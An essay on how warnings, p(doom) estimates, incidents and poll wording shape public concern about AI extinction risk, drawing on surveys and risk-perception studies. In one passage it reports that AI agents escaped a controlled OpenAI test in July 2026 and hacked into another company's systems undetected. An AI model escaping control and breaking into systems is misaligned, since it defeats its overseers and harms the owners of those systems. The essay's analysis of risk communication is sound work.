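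An estimate of AI risk can become exaggerated as people repeat it, even if no one lies. Suppose a researcher posts that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. A newspaper puts the 10% in a headline but leaves out the decade, a senator quotes the headline, and a voter hears from her brother that the people building AI expect it to kill everyone. She may think several experts agree, though everything she has heard comes from one person's estimate.

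The framework describes past scares better than it predicts new ones, because a station can either raise or lower concern. The word "amplification" also implies a true level of risk to compare the public's reaction with. Nobody knows that level for AI catastrophe, so a surge of alarm could be an exaggeration or an overdue correction.

### Small accidents as signals

An accident can alarm people far more than its damage would explain. Slovic's example in *Perception of risk* is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition, at enormous cost to the nuclear industry. A train crash that kills many people may have little effect beyond their families and friends, because people know roughly how trains crash. In Slovic's terms, a minor accident has high signal value if it suggests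 that a technology is poorly understood and that worse may follow.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled OpenAI test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

By Slovic's account, the second of those facts should alarm people more than the break-in, because it suggests that the developers did not understand or control what they had built. Many Americans already suspected this. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) had a representative panel rate AI scientists on 13 qualities from 1 to 5. The scientists did worst on avoiding unintended consequences, scoring 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general.

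A near miss can also reassure people. In 2011 Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin reported that people who learned of earlier hurricanes that had done no damage were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. In later work they found that this complacency faded when the description stressed how close the disaster had come. In the July break-in the agents escaped but nobody died, so how much it worried people may depend on which of these facts the reports emphasized. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an AI incident.

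### September 2026

Coxon's resignation post brought p(doom) to a far larger audience in September 2026. It drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, though one person can account for several views. Hubinger then backed him publicly and gave his estimate of over 10%.

Others had already given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had said up to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. If a double-digit probability were enough to cause a panic, one of these should have caused it earlier. Coxon had just given up his job and the July break-in was recent news, so the September alarm is poor evidence of how a probability alone affects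 public concern.

Axios suggests that researchers and the public understand estimates like "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most other people hear a safety warning, and they would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. But a researcher who is very unsure could also have said 0.1%. If she chose 10% because she finds it more plausible, the comparison with the plane is fair and the public hasn't simply misunderstood her.

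Who gives the number matters too. Some observers thought Hubinger had blundered, while others suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing a few weeks before selling shares to the public. Many people may be open to such suspicion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

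### What people name without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of dangers to humanity's survival, measures whether people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction without being prompted. It asks about 300 Americans, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific, to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as having named AI, but doesn't count "technology".

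| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest | 24% |

The samples are small, so the rise from 12% to 15% amounts to about nine people and could easily be due to chance. The rise from 15% to 24% is probably too large to be chance, but people who take surveys for money online may follow AI news more closely than the average American. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own, though it thinks awareness is clearly rising.

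Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people in Britain nearly the same question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the country. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. In a YouGov poll of Britons the year before, 17% picked AI from a list of threats.

The gap between 9% without a list and 17% with YouGov's list is informative because climate change moved the other way, from 58% to 38%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Heavy news coverage could therefore raise the unprompted figure without making anyone consider the danger more likely, because it would bring AI to mind and make it less embarrassing to mention.

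### The same question over time

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample each time, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from a YouGov (2023) question, which asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

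| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points while prominent people kept warning about extinction, so repeated warnings did not steadily raise it. Views of AI in general followed a similar path. In an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor reported that rise in July, well before Coxon's post.

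A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's question about concern does not separate likelihood from severity. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not at all concerned". The concern question in Grace and colleagues' survey has the same limitation.

By September 2026 the public had split along political lines in its concern about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A message that frightened everyone who read it would not produce this pattern. Kasperson and colleagues' framework offers an explanation, which is that people hear warnings through politicians they trust. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence,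 while President Trump called the warnings a hoax. But the comparison covers three years, so much of the rise among liberals may have come before the summer of 2026.

Two repeated poll questions help track opinion over that summer, though both are about AI's effects in general. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, but with about 1,300 people in each poll, chance could produce a gap of nearly four points. At least on these questions, the break-in and the p(doom) episode together had little visible effect.

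Comparing different polls can suggest much larger changes. Before the summer, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported the share of registered voters who thought AI extinction was likely. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) covers a poll that Politico commissioned in mid-September, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers one that ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published in October.

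| Source | When in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May to June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Blaze | September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | At least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

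The wording of the questions is a much more likely explanation for these figures than a real trend, in which fear would have nearly tripled over the summer and then collapsed within weeks. People will more readily say they are "somewhat concerned" that something "could" happen than call it likely or a high risk.

The same mistake is possible with polls on the pace of AI. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the figure was 64% in an October poll by AP-NORC. The two organizations used different samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that the warnings of September calmed people down.

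Two measures of concern also gave very different results in Jain's poll. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### Why no single message gets the credit

Even a clear rise in concern on an unchanged poll question would not show that Hubinger's 10% figure caused it. Within about ten weeks, Americans heard about the break-in, Coxon's resignation, AI companies' calls for a slowdown and the president's rejection of those calls. Campaigns for the November elections were also arguing about data centres, and many people were worried about their jobs. A national poll taken before and after this period measures the combined effect of all these influences.

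Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show whether the news raised concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but people who read about AI may have been more worried to begin with. A poll that happened to be under way when Coxon posted would be more useful. If pollsters had contacted people in random order, those who answered the day before and the day after should differ only by chance and by that day's news. Such a poll could isolate the effect of the first day's news, but it couldn't separate the effect of the 10% figure from that of the resignation or the word "extinction".

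### Support depends on the alternative

Policy questions are especially sensitive to wording. In June 2026, before the break-in, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about several ways to regulate AI. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but the questions described different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the range.

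The poll's questions about bans are a better test. 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters wanted a ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. If two polls offered different alternatives, a difference this large could easily hide the effect of any warning published between them.

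The institute describes its research as independent, but the title of the report makes its position fairly clear. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option for no regulation said users would be responsible for illegal activity. An opponent of regulation would have worded the choices differently. Still, the institute published its questions in full, and its finding that many voters prefer standards to a ban is not the result that would most help people who want to stop AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

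Support was also high enough in June that later events had little room to raise it. That month, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. In October, about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The questions were worded differently, so the small gap between the figures isn't evidence that support changed.

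### An hour of argument at Harvard

Longer exposure to arguments about the risk might raise people's estimates of it. At a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point jump overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to the next range, "60–80%". Kestin and Soares recorded these as 50% and 70%. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of the audience stayed in the same range.

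The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. This looks like evidence that the first exposure has the greatest effect and repetition adds little.

But people who had already heard a great deal did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, as they should have if a first hearing permanently added 12 points. The effect of a talk may fade within weeks, or the newcomers who chose to attend a talk about human extinction may have been unusually worried already. Kestin and Soares questioned people only on the night, so their survey can't show how long the change lasted. It also had no control group, and the speaker, who was promoting his own book, co-wrote the paper.

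### When the date passes

People who warn of disasters have long worried about crying wolf. In experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, participants prepared for a painful shock that never came, and the next threat frightened them less.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) estimated that American tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm record did not predict whether they would take protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so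 people evidently tolerate many of them.

Tornadoes do come, however, and each one reminds people why the warnings exist. People can only ever see predictions of apocalypse fail, as David Rode and Paul Fischbeck point out in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). They collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them had passed. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck worry that a string of failures will undermine trust in climate science, but they studied the forecasts and did not measure whether trust fell.

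Survivors will always find that no warning of human extinction has come true, even if the warnings were sound. Suppose twenty independent warnings each correctly gave a 5% chance of extinction. Humanity would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving all twenty. If there had never been any danger, survival would have been certain. Twenty missed dates therefore favour the view that there was no danger by less than 3 to 1, but most people would see them as conclusive.

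No published study appears to have measured how concern changes when the date in an AI warning passes. The closest evidence is an anecdote about the Rethink Priorities respondent whose own prediction from 1984 had not come true. Researchers could start now by recruiting people who believe a particular dated forecast and measuring their concern before and after the date. They would also need a comparison group of people who believe an undated warning, because concern might change over the same years for other reasons.

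### Whether to publish a number and a date

The best argument for publishing a probability is that vague warnings are hard to use or check. "AI could kill everyone" could mean a chance of 1 in a million or 1 in 2, and a government would respond to these very differently. A probability with a forecast window also lets critics ask where the number came from.

Stating a probability may also protect a warning's credibility. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that sometimes proved to be a false alarm. Slightly fewer false alarms did not make people follow the advice significantly more often, but adding the probability of freezing did. People who were told there was a 30% chance of something have less reason to feel deceived when it doesn't happen. However, participants could check the probabilities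 against many nights of weather, which nobody can do with p(doom).

One argument against publishing a p(doom) is that it looks more precise than the reasoning behind it, and people can easily drop its time window and definition when they repeat it. It can also shift attention from the danger to the speaker's motives, as Hubinger's did. These are reasons to explain the number carefully, but some researchers may reasonably conclude that headlines will never include the explanation.

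The case for naming a single year is weaker. A nearer date did not detectably increase concern in the job-loss experiment, and if the date passes without a catastrophe, opponents can easily attack the warning. Someone who expects a catastrophe around 2030 should still say so, since hiding it would mislead people who need to plan. But they can give the probability of one by 2030 and by 2050, and say what they expect to happen first. If they predict that AI agents will break into real systems before anything worse happens, people can check that prediction while there is still time to act.
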